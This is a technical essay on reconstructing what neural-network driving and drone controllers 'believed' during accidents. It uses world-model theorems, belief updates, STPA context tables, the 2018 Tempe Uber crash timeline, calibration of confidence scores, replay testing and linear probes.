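The estimate improves as the agent succeeds more often or handles deeper goals. Richens and colleagues conclude that learning such a policy amounts to learning an accurate model of the environment, however the agent was built or trained.

The result has little bearing on the second car. The engineer's method depends on giving the agent different goals, and the car's network doesn't accept goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that no equivalent method exists for agents that pursue only immediate results, because the behavior of even a perfect one gives no information about the transition probabilities.

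The theorem also allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 101, the error in the estimated probability is at most about 0.045 for an event that follows an action one time in ten. For an event that follows one time in a thousand, the limit is about 0.0047, nearly five times the event's probability. The agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions even if its policy treated the event as impossible, and accidents often depend on such events.

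Even for an agent that meets all the conditions, the recovered model covers how the process changes, not what state the agent took it to be in at a particular moment. Richens and colleagues say that they do not use "world model" for a representation of the current state, and they assume that the agent observes the state fully. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and also covers agents that choose partly at random, although the estimates from those agents are less accurate. The recovered model still describes only how the environment behaves. An investigator could use it as evidence of what the weights encode, but not to fill in "person in path: no" for the moment of the crash.

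### Models that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues treat an agent's model as partly the observer's contribution. They describe an agent by its internal state *x*, the action *r*(*x*) it takes in that state, and a rule *u*(*x*, *o*) that gives its next internal state after a sensor reading *o*. The observer assigns to each internal state a set ψ(*x*) of process states, which the observer interprets as those the agent considers possible. For example, an observer might assign the set of all room temperatures below 20 degrees to a thermostat's "heater on" state.

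The observer isn't free to assign just any sets. Start with the process states in ψ(*x*), and work out where each would lead after the agent's action and what sensor reading it would produce. Keep only the next states that fit the actual reading. All of these must lie within the set assigned to the agent's next internal state:

update(ψ(*x*), *r*(*x*), *o*) ⊆ ψ(*u*(*x*, *o*))

The next set may be larger than necessary, which Virgo and colleagues interpret as forgetting. They prove that if an agent can keep a process within acceptable limits indefinitely from at least some starting condition, then at least one consistent assignment exists.

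Virgo and colleagues use a doorstop to show how little having a model can mean. A doorstop has one internal state and receives no information, but the theorem applies to it because it holds the door open. An observer can assign it a set of door positions that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. They contrast it with a detective's set of suspects, which shrinks as clues come in.

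An investigator may therefore describe a network as if it held certain values, provided that the description stays consistent over the whole recorded drive, not just at the crash. The investigator must also take responsibility for the choices that Virgo and colleagues leave to the observer, which are where the agent ends, what it is supposed to achieve, and how to interpret the way it achieves this. The theorem does not guarantee a suitable description of the accident, because the car did not stay within acceptable limits. But the investigator may attribute to the agent a model of an environment other than the one it is in. For a trained network, an obvious candidate is the world as the training data represented it.

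### The belief update and networks without memory

Probability theory provides a standard for how a controller should use its feedback when it can observe a process only in part. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability that the process is in state *s*. After an action *a* and a new observation *o*′, the updated probability of each state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = *P*(*o*′ | *s*′) × Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o*′ | *b*, *a*)

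The sum updates the old probabilities for how the process may have changed. The first factor then raises the probability of states in which the new observation was likely and lowers the others. The denominator makes the results add up to one. Mathematicians call *b* a belief state, but it is a list of numbers that a program can store.

The formula includes each part of a process model. The list *b* represents the current state, as far as the controller can determine it, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) describes how the process changes, and *P*(*o*′ | *s*′) describes the sensors. Leveson says a process model must also include the sensors' relevant properties.

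Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of what the update could have done for the first car. Suppose that at dusk the detector lists a pedestrian in 10 percent of images when a person is in the path and in 1 percent when nobody is. Suppose also that the probability of a person in the path starts at 1 percent, that nobody enters or leaves the path in the meantime, and that errors in different images are independent. The odds that someone is there are then multiplied by 0.1/0.01 = 10 each time the detector lists a pedestrian, and by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, each time it doesn't.

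| Image | Detector lists a pedestrian | Probability of a person in the path | Person on the tracker's map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 9% | no |
| 2 | no | 8% | no |
| 3 | yes | 48% | no |

After the third image, most engineers would want the car to brake, but the tracker's two-in-a-row rule keeps the person off the map. In practice, 48 percent would be too high, because a reflection that causes one detection error is likely to cause another.

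Now take the policy network in the second car, and assume that it has no memory. It computes

*a* = *f*(*o*)

The command depends only on the current image. The network can't carry out the update because it has no *b* from the previous image to start with. If it extracts as much from each image as the detector does, the best it can do is start from the same 1 percent every time. After the third image, it is back at the 9 percent in the first row.

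Having no memory of earlier observations does no harm when a single observation contains everything relevant to the decision. A thermostat with an accurate thermometer doesn't need earlier readings. But memory matters when the decision depends on something one image doesn't show, such as the speed of a cyclist or a pedestrian who has just gone behind a van. Engineers often deal with speed by feeding the network several recent images at once. If the network receives only the last four images, a pedestrian who has been out of sight for five has no influence on the command.

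If a network processes each image separately and a pedestrian disappears behind a van, an investigator should report that the controller had no variable for people out of sight, and that its designers chose an architecture that couldn't keep one. It would be inaccurate to report that the network "forgot" the pedestrian, because it had no means of remembering anyone. For a pedestrian in plain view, the network may still have a state estimate in its activations, but that estimate lasts only until the next image.

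### Networks with memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers *h* from one moment to the next:

*h*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), then *a*ₜ = *k*(*h*ₜ)

Like the belief update, this combines an old store with a new observation to produce a new store, from which the network computes its action. But training only adjusts *g* and *k* until the network acts well, so *h* need not contain the probabilities in *b*.

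Wentworth works out when a controller's memory would have to contain them. He gives four conditions:

- The controller makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives at different times, so the controller has to keep some of it until it decides.
- Keeping information is costly, and the controller keeps as little as it can.
- Later information can present the controller with many different problems. For any two different sets of probabilities, at least one of these problems has a different best solution.

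Under these conditions, the controller's memory must be equivalent to the probabilities of the possible states. It may encode them in any form, but it distinguishes between two histories exactly when they lead to different probabilities.

A driving network satisfies these conditions only loosely. Its decisions aren't optimal, and there may have been no pressure to keep its memory minimal. The last condition matters most for a network with a narrow task. If the only decision is whether to brake, the network can do well with a running score for "something ahead" that lumps together pedestrians, parked cars and fallen branches. An investigator who searched its memory for a "person in path" variable might not find one, even if the network had worked properly for years.

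Other networks get their memory from a stored record. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can take in a long sequence of past observations each time it computes an action. Or a program may save notes that the network wrote and feed them back later. Both arrangements leave a record that an investigator can read, such as a note that a pedestrian went behind the van. The record shows what was available to the network, but not whether the command depended on it. The investigator can examine that by deleting the note and rerunning the network.

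### A working definition

Several of the seven answers are compatible, because some of a process model's contents change from moment to moment and others don't. The analyst can define a network's process model in two parts.

The state estimate is the set of values the controller held for the process-model variables when it made the decision, in whatever form it used them to compute its action. In the first car this is the map, and in the second it is whatever information about the variables the activations contain, together with any memory. The analyst should mark each value as recorded if it comes from a log, or inferred if it comes from tests on the activations or from behavior. If no test finds a value, the analyst should enter "none identified" and treat the network as a control algorithm for that variable.

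The learned assumptions are the patterns in the training data that the network's weights depend on, such as pedestrians standing out from their background. The designers' beliefs about the network belong one level up, in the designers' own process model, where they may explain why the training data lacked pedestrians in dark coats at dusk.

A state estimate is flawed, for the purposes of an accident analysis, if a recorded or inferred value differs from the true one and correcting it would have changed the control action. If *v* is the value held, *v*\* the true value and *c* the rule that turns values into actions, with everything else unchanged, the two conditions are

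*v* ≠ *v*\* and *c*(*v*) ≠ *c*(*v*\*)

The first car's map meets both conditions. It showed no person in the path when there was one, and the planner would have braked if the map had shown one. If the map had labeled the pedestrian a cyclist and the planner braked for pedestrians and cyclists alike, the label would have been wrong but would not have been a flaw in this sense.

The second condition can miss a flaw when several stored values represent the same process-model variable. If two of the Mars Polar Lander's legs had produced false signals and only one indicator were corrected, the other would still have shut down the engines, so neither would have counted as a flaw. The analyst should therefore correct all the values that represent the variable, in this case "on the surface", at the same time.

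The analyst has to state both what the value was and when it was wrong. Suppose the map had been right until the first car was 10 meters from the pedestrian and had then stopped showing them. The map would have been flawed, because correcting it would have changed the command, but the car could no longer have stopped in time.

Learned assumptions are harder to test this way. An analyst can change one value on a map and leave everything else alone, but no single weight holds the assumption that pedestrians stand out from their background. Retraining the network with more examples of dark coats would change many weights, and with them the network's behavior in other scenes. If the retrained network brakes, that supports the analyst's explanation, but it doesn't show that the lack of dark coats in the training data was the only problem with the old network.

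## Reconstructing what a perception network reported

If a vehicle has logged its perception network's outputs, an investigator can compare the values the controller held with the true ones, much as JPL's board did with the touchdown indicator on the Mars Polar Lander. The work goes in this order:

1. Describe the unsafe control action and its context, leaving out the cause.
2. Derive from the hazards the process-model variables that make the action unsafe.
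3. Read the value of each variable from the log, moment by moment.
4. Set each value beside the true one, using evidence from outside the network where possible.
5. Correct each wrong value and ask whether the control action would have changed in time.

A vehicle's log holds far more values than the analysis needs, and some will be wrong even on drives that end safely. An investigator who starts with the log will tend to pick whatever looks strangest.

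### Deriving the variables: a train door

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives a procedure for the second step. His example is a controller that opens and closes the doors of a train. It has three hazards: the doors close on a person in the doorway, they open while the train is moving or away from a platform, or people can't get out in an emergency. Each hazard names conditions, and the conditions become variables. The analyst lists the combinations of their values and marks the ones in which a command, or its absence, is hazardous. Thomas calls the result a context table. This one merges his two tables for the "open doors" command:

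| Train | Emergency | Position | Doors commanded open | Doors not commanded open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Hazardous | Safe |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Hazardous | Safe |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Safe, unless too late | Hazardous |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Hazardous | Safe |
| Stopped | No | At platform | Safe | Hazardous if a person is in the doorway |

There is a hidden conflict in the second row, because people may need to escape a fire on a moving train. Thomas suggests resolving it outside the door controller, for example by letting passengers walk through to the next car while the brakes stop the train.

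Thomas argues that a controller's process model must contain at least the variables in its context table. These variables also replace vague words about timing. For example, "the robotic arm captures the spacecraft too early" becomes "the arm captures the spacecraft while its thrusters are on", which an investigator can check against a record. Thomas concedes that the method still depends on the analyst to think of the relevant variables.

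Suppose a train's doors open 20 meters short of the platform. The controller's log records the train as stopped at the platform, with no emergency and a clear doorway. The position is wrong, and so is the doorway value, because a passenger was leaning on the doors. With the position corrected, the row above in the table applies, and the doors should stay shut. Correcting the doorway value alone leaves the command unchanged, so only the wrong position explains why the doors opened.

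### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an automated test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its driving system. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) placed the probable cause in the human supervision of the vehicle, a separate control loop from the one that perceived the road and controlled the brakes.

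In that inner loop, the unsafe control action was that the driving system did not command braking while a pedestrian was crossing toward the SUV's lane and would be in its path when it arrived. The hazard is that the SUV strikes someone, so the context table needs these variables:

- whether anyone will be in the SUV's path when it arrives;
- whether there is a clear way around them;
- the SUV's distance and speed.

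The object's class belongs one level below these variables, since the SUV must avoid a cyclist as well as a pedestrian in the same place. Thomas arranges variables in a hierarchy. In a radiotherapy machine, for example, the area the beam will hit depends on the patient's position, which depends on the table's position. In Uber's system, an object's predicted path depended on its current position, its tracking history (the list of its earlier positions) and its goal, a typical course that the software assigned according to class and location. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, generally got the goal of driving along that lane.

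The class came from software that combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The class could be vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". NTSB describes the software's inputs and outputs but not its internal design. The inputs and outputs are enough for a reconstruction from logs.

Uber first gave investigators a summary of the data and later, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. The investigators used the playback to build a timeline. The table below condenses that timeline and adds the pedestrian's position.

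| Seconds to impact | Assigned class | Predicted path | Planned action | Where she was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Continue | Turn lanes, 3 m from the median |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stays in place, outside SUV's path | Continue | Turn lanes |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays in place, outside SUV's path | Continue | Turn lanes |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the SUV | Continue | Entering the left lane |
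| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between left lane and staying in place | Continue; slow for a right turn ahead | Left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays in place, outside SUV's path | As before | Left lane |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | As before | Left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays in place, partly in SUV's path | Steer around her to the right | Entering the SUV's lane |
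| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Suppress braking for 1 second | SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Along the SUV's lane, fully in its path | Sound an alert, slow gradually | SUV's lane |

The true value of "in the SUV's path on arrival" was yes throughout. Most of the evidence for the pedestrian's position comes from the SUV's own sensors, so it needs an independent check. The road's dimensions put the start of the left lane about 6 meters from the median curb, so she covered about 3 meters between 5.6 and 3.9 seconds before impact, or 1.8 meters per second. At that pace she would have crossed the 4.1-meter lane and entered the SUV's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, when the software first placed her there. At impact she would have been slightly right of the middle of that lane, which fits the damage slightly right of center on the SUV's front. NTSB also found that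 Volvo's own recorders agreed with Uber's data on the SUV's speed.

### Class, history and goal

Three errors contributed to the wrong predicted path, but a perception network could have produced only one of them, the changing classification of the pedestrian. The software classified her as a vehicle, as "other" and as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, and it switched several times between vehicle and "other" in little more than a second.

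Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software reclassified the pedestrian as a bicycle and predicted that it would stay where it was. A tenth of a second later, it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. By then the sensors had tracked her for three seconds, and her positions showed her walking steadily across the road.

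The software also had no goal to assign to people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed velocity, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

At one point the NTSB says the software never classed her as a pedestrian because the goal was missing. But the NTSB also describes the software as assigning the class first and choosing the goal based on it. The missing goal could lead to a wrong path, but it doesn't explain why the software misclassified her.

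### When braking had to begin

Correcting a value can only have prevented the collision if the SUV still had room to respond. It was traveling at about 19.7 meters per second (44 miles per hour), and the software limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². At that rate the stopping distance is

*d* = *v*² / 2*a* = 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 m

Without braking, the SUV covers 28 meters in 28 / 19.7 ≈ 1.4 seconds, so braking had to begin about 1.4 seconds before the impact. Stopping over that distance takes twice as long, 2.8 seconds, because the SUV's average speed while braking is half its initial speed.

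This calculation assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber's software also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, which means that it needed 1.4 seconds just to reach 7 m/s². The Tempe police measured what the tires and road would have allowed, an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². The deadline depends on which of these figures the investigator uses:

| Braking | Stopping distance | Latest start before impact |
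|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² at once | 22 m | 1.1 s |
| 7 m/s² at once | 28 m | 1.4 s |
| 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³ | 41 m | 2.1 s |

The NTSB estimated a deadline of about 2 seconds for maximum braking. It appears to have used the duration of the stop as the deadline, which is earlier than necessary.

These deadlines are for a complete stop, but the SUV could have missed her without stopping. Volvo simulated its factory-installed emergency braking, which was inactive during the crash, in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Braking began 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 variations, because slowing the SUV gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the impact speed was below 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is weak evidence of what real sensors would have detected that night.

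### Which wrong values mattered

Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the predicted path lay outside the SUV's path. This error changed the outcome, because the software could have stopped the SUV within its own braking limits if it had predicted the path correctly at any time up to 2.1 seconds before impact.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted that a stationary object lay partly in the lane and planned to steer around it to the right, the direction in which the pedestrian was walking. A correct prediction at that moment would have come 0.1 seconds before the 1.4-second deadline, but it would have been too late if braking had to build up gradually. An investigator should report that this result depends on the braking assumption.

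By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software correctly predicted that the pedestrian would be in the SUV's path. It still misclassified her as a bicycle and had assigned that bicycle the goal of riding along the SUV's lane, but correcting the class would not have led to braking. Based on the NTSB's speeds, the SUV was about 22 meters away, and avoiding her by braking alone required about 8.4 m/s². Because this was over the limit, the software suppressed braking for a second, under a rule that Uber had introduced out of concern about false alarms. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, since it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of that second would have cut the impact speed from 17 m/s to about 8 m/s. The control algorithm decided not to brake even though the software had correctly predicted that she would be in the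 SUV's path.

NTSB attributes the wrong path to the class, the discarded history and the missing goal together. Its description of the rules allows an investigator to test them separately on paper:

- If only the class at 2.6 seconds had been right, the software would have had a newly classed pedestrian with no history and no goal. It would still have had no basis for predicting a crossing, so that single wrong label made no difference.
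- If the class had been pedestrian from the first detection, it would not have changed and the software would have kept the history. NTSB writes that the software "might" then have predicted a crossing.
- If the software had kept the history while the class went on changing, it would have had the evidence of her steady walk. Whether it would have predicted a crossing depends on how it weighed her past positions against the goal of a vehicle or bicycle.
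- If Uber had only added a goal for crossing away from a crosswalk, nothing would have changed, because the goal would have applied to pedestrians and the software never classed her as one.

These tests suggest that the cause was a changing class combined with a rule that discarded history at each change. How to classify the two errors is a separate question.

### Confidence scores and calibration

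Many classifiers return a confidence score between 0 and 1 with each class. NTSB's timeline has no scores, but other logs do, and it is tempting to read "bicycle: 0.9" as a 90 percent degree of belief. A classifier typically computes a raw number *z* for each class and converts these numbers into scores *s* that add up to 1:

*s*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the raw numbers are 2 for bicycle, 1 for "other" and 0 for pedestrian, which give scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an engineer adds a step that doubles every raw number, the scores become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The order of the classes stays the same in every image, so a planner that reads only the top class behaves as before. A person whose confidence rose from 67 to 87 percent would normally have learned something or be willing to take a bigger risk, but here neither the evidence nor the planner's behavior has changed.

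Whether 0.67 or 0.87 is the better score depends on how often the classifier is right. Its scores are calibrated if, among all outputs with a score of *p*, a fraction *p* is correct:

*P*(correct | score = *p*) = *p*

Imagine 1,000 test outputs of "bicycle" with a score of 0.9:

| Conditions | Outputs | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 900 | 850 | 94% |
| Night | 100 | 50 | 50% |
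| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The classifier is calibrated at this score over the whole test set, but at night its outputs with this score are right only half the time. For a crash at night, an investigator should record the score as an output and put the 50 percent beside it. That percentage has to come from test results because the vehicle's log doesn't contain it. It describes a group of outputs, not the specific output being investigated. If the test set contained nobody pushing a bicycle in the dark, no one knows how often a score of 0.9 is right in such scenes.

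The belief update in the invented pedestrian accident used frequencies of this kind. If the formula used raw scores instead, the resulting probability would be reliable only to the extent that the scores were calibrated.

### Logs that keep only the top class

A log may hold only the highest-scoring class at each moment. Suppose that the scores in one image are 0.36 for vehicle, 0.35 for "other" and 0.29 for pedestrian, and that the first two swap in the next image. The log would show "vehicle, other", just as it would if the scores had swung from 0.95 for vehicle to 0.95 for "other". In the first case, the network's output hardly changed, and code that used all the scores could have responded to a possible person throughout. In the second, the investigator would look in the network or its input for the cause of the swing.

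NTSB's timeline also lists only changes, with each value persisting until the next. For the interval from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds, it shows only that the class alternated several times, so an investigator can't tell which class the software held at 3.0 seconds. The gap matters little in this crash because the predicted paths for both classes lay outside the SUV's path.

### Replaying the data

An investigator who has the sensor data and the exact software version (2018.071.3p1 for the SUV) can run the data through the software again. This can recover values that the log left out, such as the scores of the classes that scored below the top one.

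Before changing the software, an investigator must check that a replay of the unaltered version reproduces the logged outputs, because it might not. Uber's software, for example, gave priority partly to recent observations when it combined data from different sensors, so it might assign different classes if a replay delivered the radar and lidar data with slightly different timing. Without this check, the investigator can't tell whether a later difference comes from a deliberate change to the software or from the replay itself.

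Replaying the data on altered software tests what a change would have done. After the crash, Uber tested a September 2018 version, which kept an object's history when its class changed and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber reported that this version correctly classified the pedestrian at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

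NTSB published two differing descriptions of this test. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through software that also contained "other changes". The final report describes a simulation that included the surroundings and the known positions of the pedestrian. Recorded sensor data tests whether the new software can recognize her, whereas a simulated scene may be easier or harder to classify than the real one.

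On either description, the test doesn't show which change prevented the collision. An investigator could test the crash version with every combination of the improved classification, the retained history and the new goal, which makes eight versions including the original. If retained history alone led to timely braking, the changing class would no longer be enough to explain the crash.

A replay of recorded data is also valid only until the software acts differently than it did in the recording. Once the altered software brakes, the SUV would be farther back than in the recording, so the remaining sensor data would show the scene from positions it had not yet reached. From then on, the investigator needs a simulator, with assumptions about the sensors and how the pedestrian would have moved.

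### When nobody saved the sensor data

Without sensor data, an investigator may still learn from the log what the network reported, but can't rerun the network on the same input. Video is a poor substitute for lidar. In the Tempe recordings, the pedestrian first becomes visible about 2 seconds before impact, but lidar had detected an object 3 seconds earlier, so the video alone would suggest that the SUV had far less warning than it did. Investigators who visited the site at night also found visibility considerably better than in the dashboard video.

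Investigators can also restage the scene. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, drove the same model of Volvo toward a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car's factory-installed braking avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the impact speed. Such tests can show how often a system handles similar scenes, but not what a network computed on the night of the accident, because the dummy, the light and the angle all differ at least slightly from the original.

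### Signs of a bad reconstruction

A reader can often spot a weak reconstruction without access to the log:

- The investigator chose the variables after reading the log. In Tempe, the changing class is the most striking entry, and it could easily lead someone to make "pedestrian: yes or no" the main variable. The context table asks whether anyone will be in the SUV's path.
- The "true" values come from the output under examination. The pedestrian's position needed a check against the road's dimensions and the damage to the SUV.
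- The list of wrong values has no deadline. The label "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds was wrong, but correcting it could not have changed the command.
- The conclusion depends on one braking figure, and the investigator gives no others.
- The investigator fills a gap in the log with a guess, such as a definite class at 3.0 seconds.
- A replay changes several parts of the software at once and credits one of them with the result.

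Looking only at the crash is another weakness. Uber's test vehicles had driven this route about 50,000 times, and an investigator could use the earlier logs, if Uber kept them, to check how often an object's class changed on uneventful trips. If it changed often, the investigator would have to explain why the changes mattered in the crash, perhaps because few of the earlier objects were moving toward the SUV's lane.

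## Reconstructing what a policy network responded to

The NTSB had Uber's log of the class, predicted path and planned action at each stage of the Tempe crash. A policy network may leave no such record. The hypothetical car's single network turns each camera image into a steering angle and a brake command, so its log might hold only the images, the car's speed and the commands. That log would show that the car did not brake, but not whether anything in the network represented the pedestrian.

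Investigators can try three ways to determine what a policy network responded to. The easiest is to change the input and see how the network's command changes, which requires only a working copy of the network. Fitting a probe to the activations takes more work because it requires access to the network's internal numbers and many labeled scenes. Altering the activations and seeing how the command changes takes the most work because the investigator usually needs a probe first to know what to alter.

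### Changing the input

An investigator can lighten the pedestrian's coat in the recorded images, change nothing else and rerun the network. If the network now commands braking, its output in this scene depends on the brightness of the coat. That doesn't show that the network computed "person in path", since a pale mailbox in the same spot might also have triggered the brakes. The investigator can test this by editing one in.

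An edit that erases an object must not leave other clues to it. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects from driving videos and had five people rate the results of three editing programs. The researchers chose the best program but still discarded some scenes, such as those where a vehicle was gone but the red glare of its taillights remained.

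Input tests can also reveal an unexpected dependence. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 simulated scenes. Their policies left the road more often and made less progress when no other vehicle was present, although an empty road should be easier to drive. The effect shrank with more training scenes. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the policies had come to rely on other traffic because the training data nearly always contained some.

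### RL-STPA: a simulated drone in the wind

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) built a hazard analysis around tests like these. They keep STPA's opening step but replace the control structure with a list of mission phases, because they consider a network trained end to end too hard to divide into control elements. For each phase, the analyst identifies unsafe control actions and varies the conditions to find out when those actions occur. The findings lead to changes in the training, and the cycle repeats.

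Senczyszyn and colleagues' example is a simulated quadrotor that delivers packages in a forest, using lidar, GPS and inertial sensors. It must stay at least 0.25 meters from obstacles and fly no faster than 15 m/s. They trained one policy for the whole mission, over 20 million time steps. They divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, and published results for the obstacle avoidance test. In that test, the drone starts in front of an obstacle and has to reach a point the same distance behind it.

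| Wind | Runs that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 84–100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% | 84–100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% | 76–99% |
| 9 m/s | 55% | 34–74% |
| 18 m/s | 40% | 22–61% |

The intervals are based on an assumed 20 runs at every wind speed, the number Senczyszyn and colleagues give for calm air and for 9 m/s. The drop between those two conditions is too large to be chance, but the difference between 9 and 18 m/s could easily be chance. About 380 runs would narrow the interval around 55 percent to five points either way, which is feasible in a simulator.

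A run could also count as a success despite a hazard. In calm air with a single tree, every run succeeded, but the drone came closer to the tree than the minimum separation of 0.25 meters, and the analysis lists coming that close as a hazard. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 m/s, though they changed the reward to penalize close passes in later training. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90 percent.

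They attribute the failures in wind mainly to an unsafe control action, UCA-4, in which the policy does not apply "obstacle avoidance" with enough magnitude. But obstacle avoidance is a result, not a command that the policy issues. They also list UCA-4 in their table under actions that stop too soon or last too long, although applying the wrong amount of force is a different error from applying it for the wrong length of time. An investigator could better describe the action as, for example, "the policy commands too little sideways thrust while the drone is drifting toward a tree", and check that description against the logged commands.

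Mission phases are a sensible way to choose test conditions, but they don't replace the control structure. An analyst can draw a controller as a box without examining its internals, by listing the commands that leave it and the feedback that enters it. For this drone, the list would have shown that no sensor measures wind.

### Three explanations for the failures

The policy may have had no estimate of the wind. It may have relied on a relation between command and motion that holds only in calm air. Or it may have responded in the right direction but too weakly. Under the two-part definition of a network's process model, the first would be a gap in the state estimate, the second a wrong learned assumption, and the third a fault in the control algorithm.

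The missing wind sensor doesn't establish which of the three explanations is correct, because a policy could infer the wind from other readings. For example, a drone that tilts without speeding up is probably holding its position against a wind. The success rates don't distinguish the explanations either, since all three predict more failures as the wind rises. Senczyszyn and colleagues report that at 9 m/s the magnitude was sometimes too low and sometimes too high, which is evidence against a response that is merely too weak.

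Further tests could separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No value for wind | Give the policy readings that differ only in the signs of wind, such as tilt without acceleration, and fit a probe for wind speed | The commands barely change, and the probe does no better than guessing |
| Calm-air assumption about motion | In calm air, make the drone heavier or its motors slower | The drone fails in much the same way without any wind |
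| Response too weak | Compare the logged commands with those of a conventional controller that receives the true wind speed | The policy pushes in the same direction as the conventional controller, but less |

Running the conventional controller also tests whether the task is possible. An 18 m/s wind exceeds the drone's speed limit. If that limit applies to airspeed, the drone could not hold its position in such a wind, whatever the policy commanded.

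More than one explanation may be true. A policy that has no value for wind will probably also move as if the air were calm. The investigator could then add a wind reading to the policy's inputs and retrain it, with and without windy scenes, to see which change helps. Senczyszyn and colleagues planned only to retrain in wind, at 3 million steps per wind level, and left the results for later work. Better performance after that training would not show which explanation was right, because training in wind could fix all three faults.

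### Reading a variable from the activations

A linear probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. An investigator who wants to know whether the car's policy network held a value for "person in path" would proceed as follows:

1. Collect many scenes in which the true answer is known, some with a person in the path and some without.
2. Run the network on each scene, with its weights frozen, and save the activations of one layer.
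3. Train the probe to predict the true answer from those activations. It may only multiply each activation by a weight, add up the products and turn the sum into a probability.
4. Test the probe on scenes that it has not seen.
5. Train a second probe of the same kind on the raw input, and compare the two.
6. Apply the probe to the activations from the accident.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could compute the answer itself. The comparison in step 5 guards against the same problem, since a probe that does equally well on the raw input gives no evidence of what the network computed.

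Suppose that a layer has only two activations, *g* = (2, −1), and that the trained probe has the weights *w* = (1.5, 0.5) and the constant *b* = −1. Its score is

*w* · *g* + *b* = 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5

and the probability is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. The investigator could enter "person in path: yes, inferred" in the analysis.

The network may not have used this value. Suppose that the rest of the network computes the brake command from *u* = *g*₁ − 3*g*₂, which here equals 5. Adding the probe's weights to the activations changes them to (3.5, −0.5). This raises the probe's score to 4 and its probability to 0.98, but *u* is still 5. The activations contain the information that a person is in the path, but the brake command does not depend on it.

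A probe can decode a variable that the network doesn't use, because training doesn't necessarily remove information the output doesn't need. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with the variable. If most scenes with a person in the path also have a crosswalk, the probe can score well by detecting crosswalks. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) describes a similar problem in the driving network itself, where context such as weather, road layout or traffic density can make what a car perceives correlate with the plan it learns without one causing the other.

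A failed probe is also weak evidence, because the network may represent the variable in another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

Jeon and colleagues used probes to find when a policy's activations showed a vehicle that was about to hit the car. They divided the surroundings into an 8 × 8 grid and trained probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. In a policy trained to imitate recorded drivers, the probes' signal became concentrated near the car only in the last second before a collision. That would generally be too late, since the SUV in Tempe needed 1.1 seconds' notice to stop even with the hardest braking the road allowed. A policy trained by reinforcement learning showed a similar pattern, but it collided too rarely for a firm result.

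### Good predictions without a coherent map

High probe accuracy does not show that a network's information forms a usable model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. The three sets of training routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with random variations in street length, and random walks. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time.

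Vafa and colleagues then tested for coherence. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network that tracks its position should allow the same continuations after both. The networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 out of a perfect 1 on this test, in the order of the training sets above. When they reconstructed the street map implied by the directions of the network trained on random walks, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

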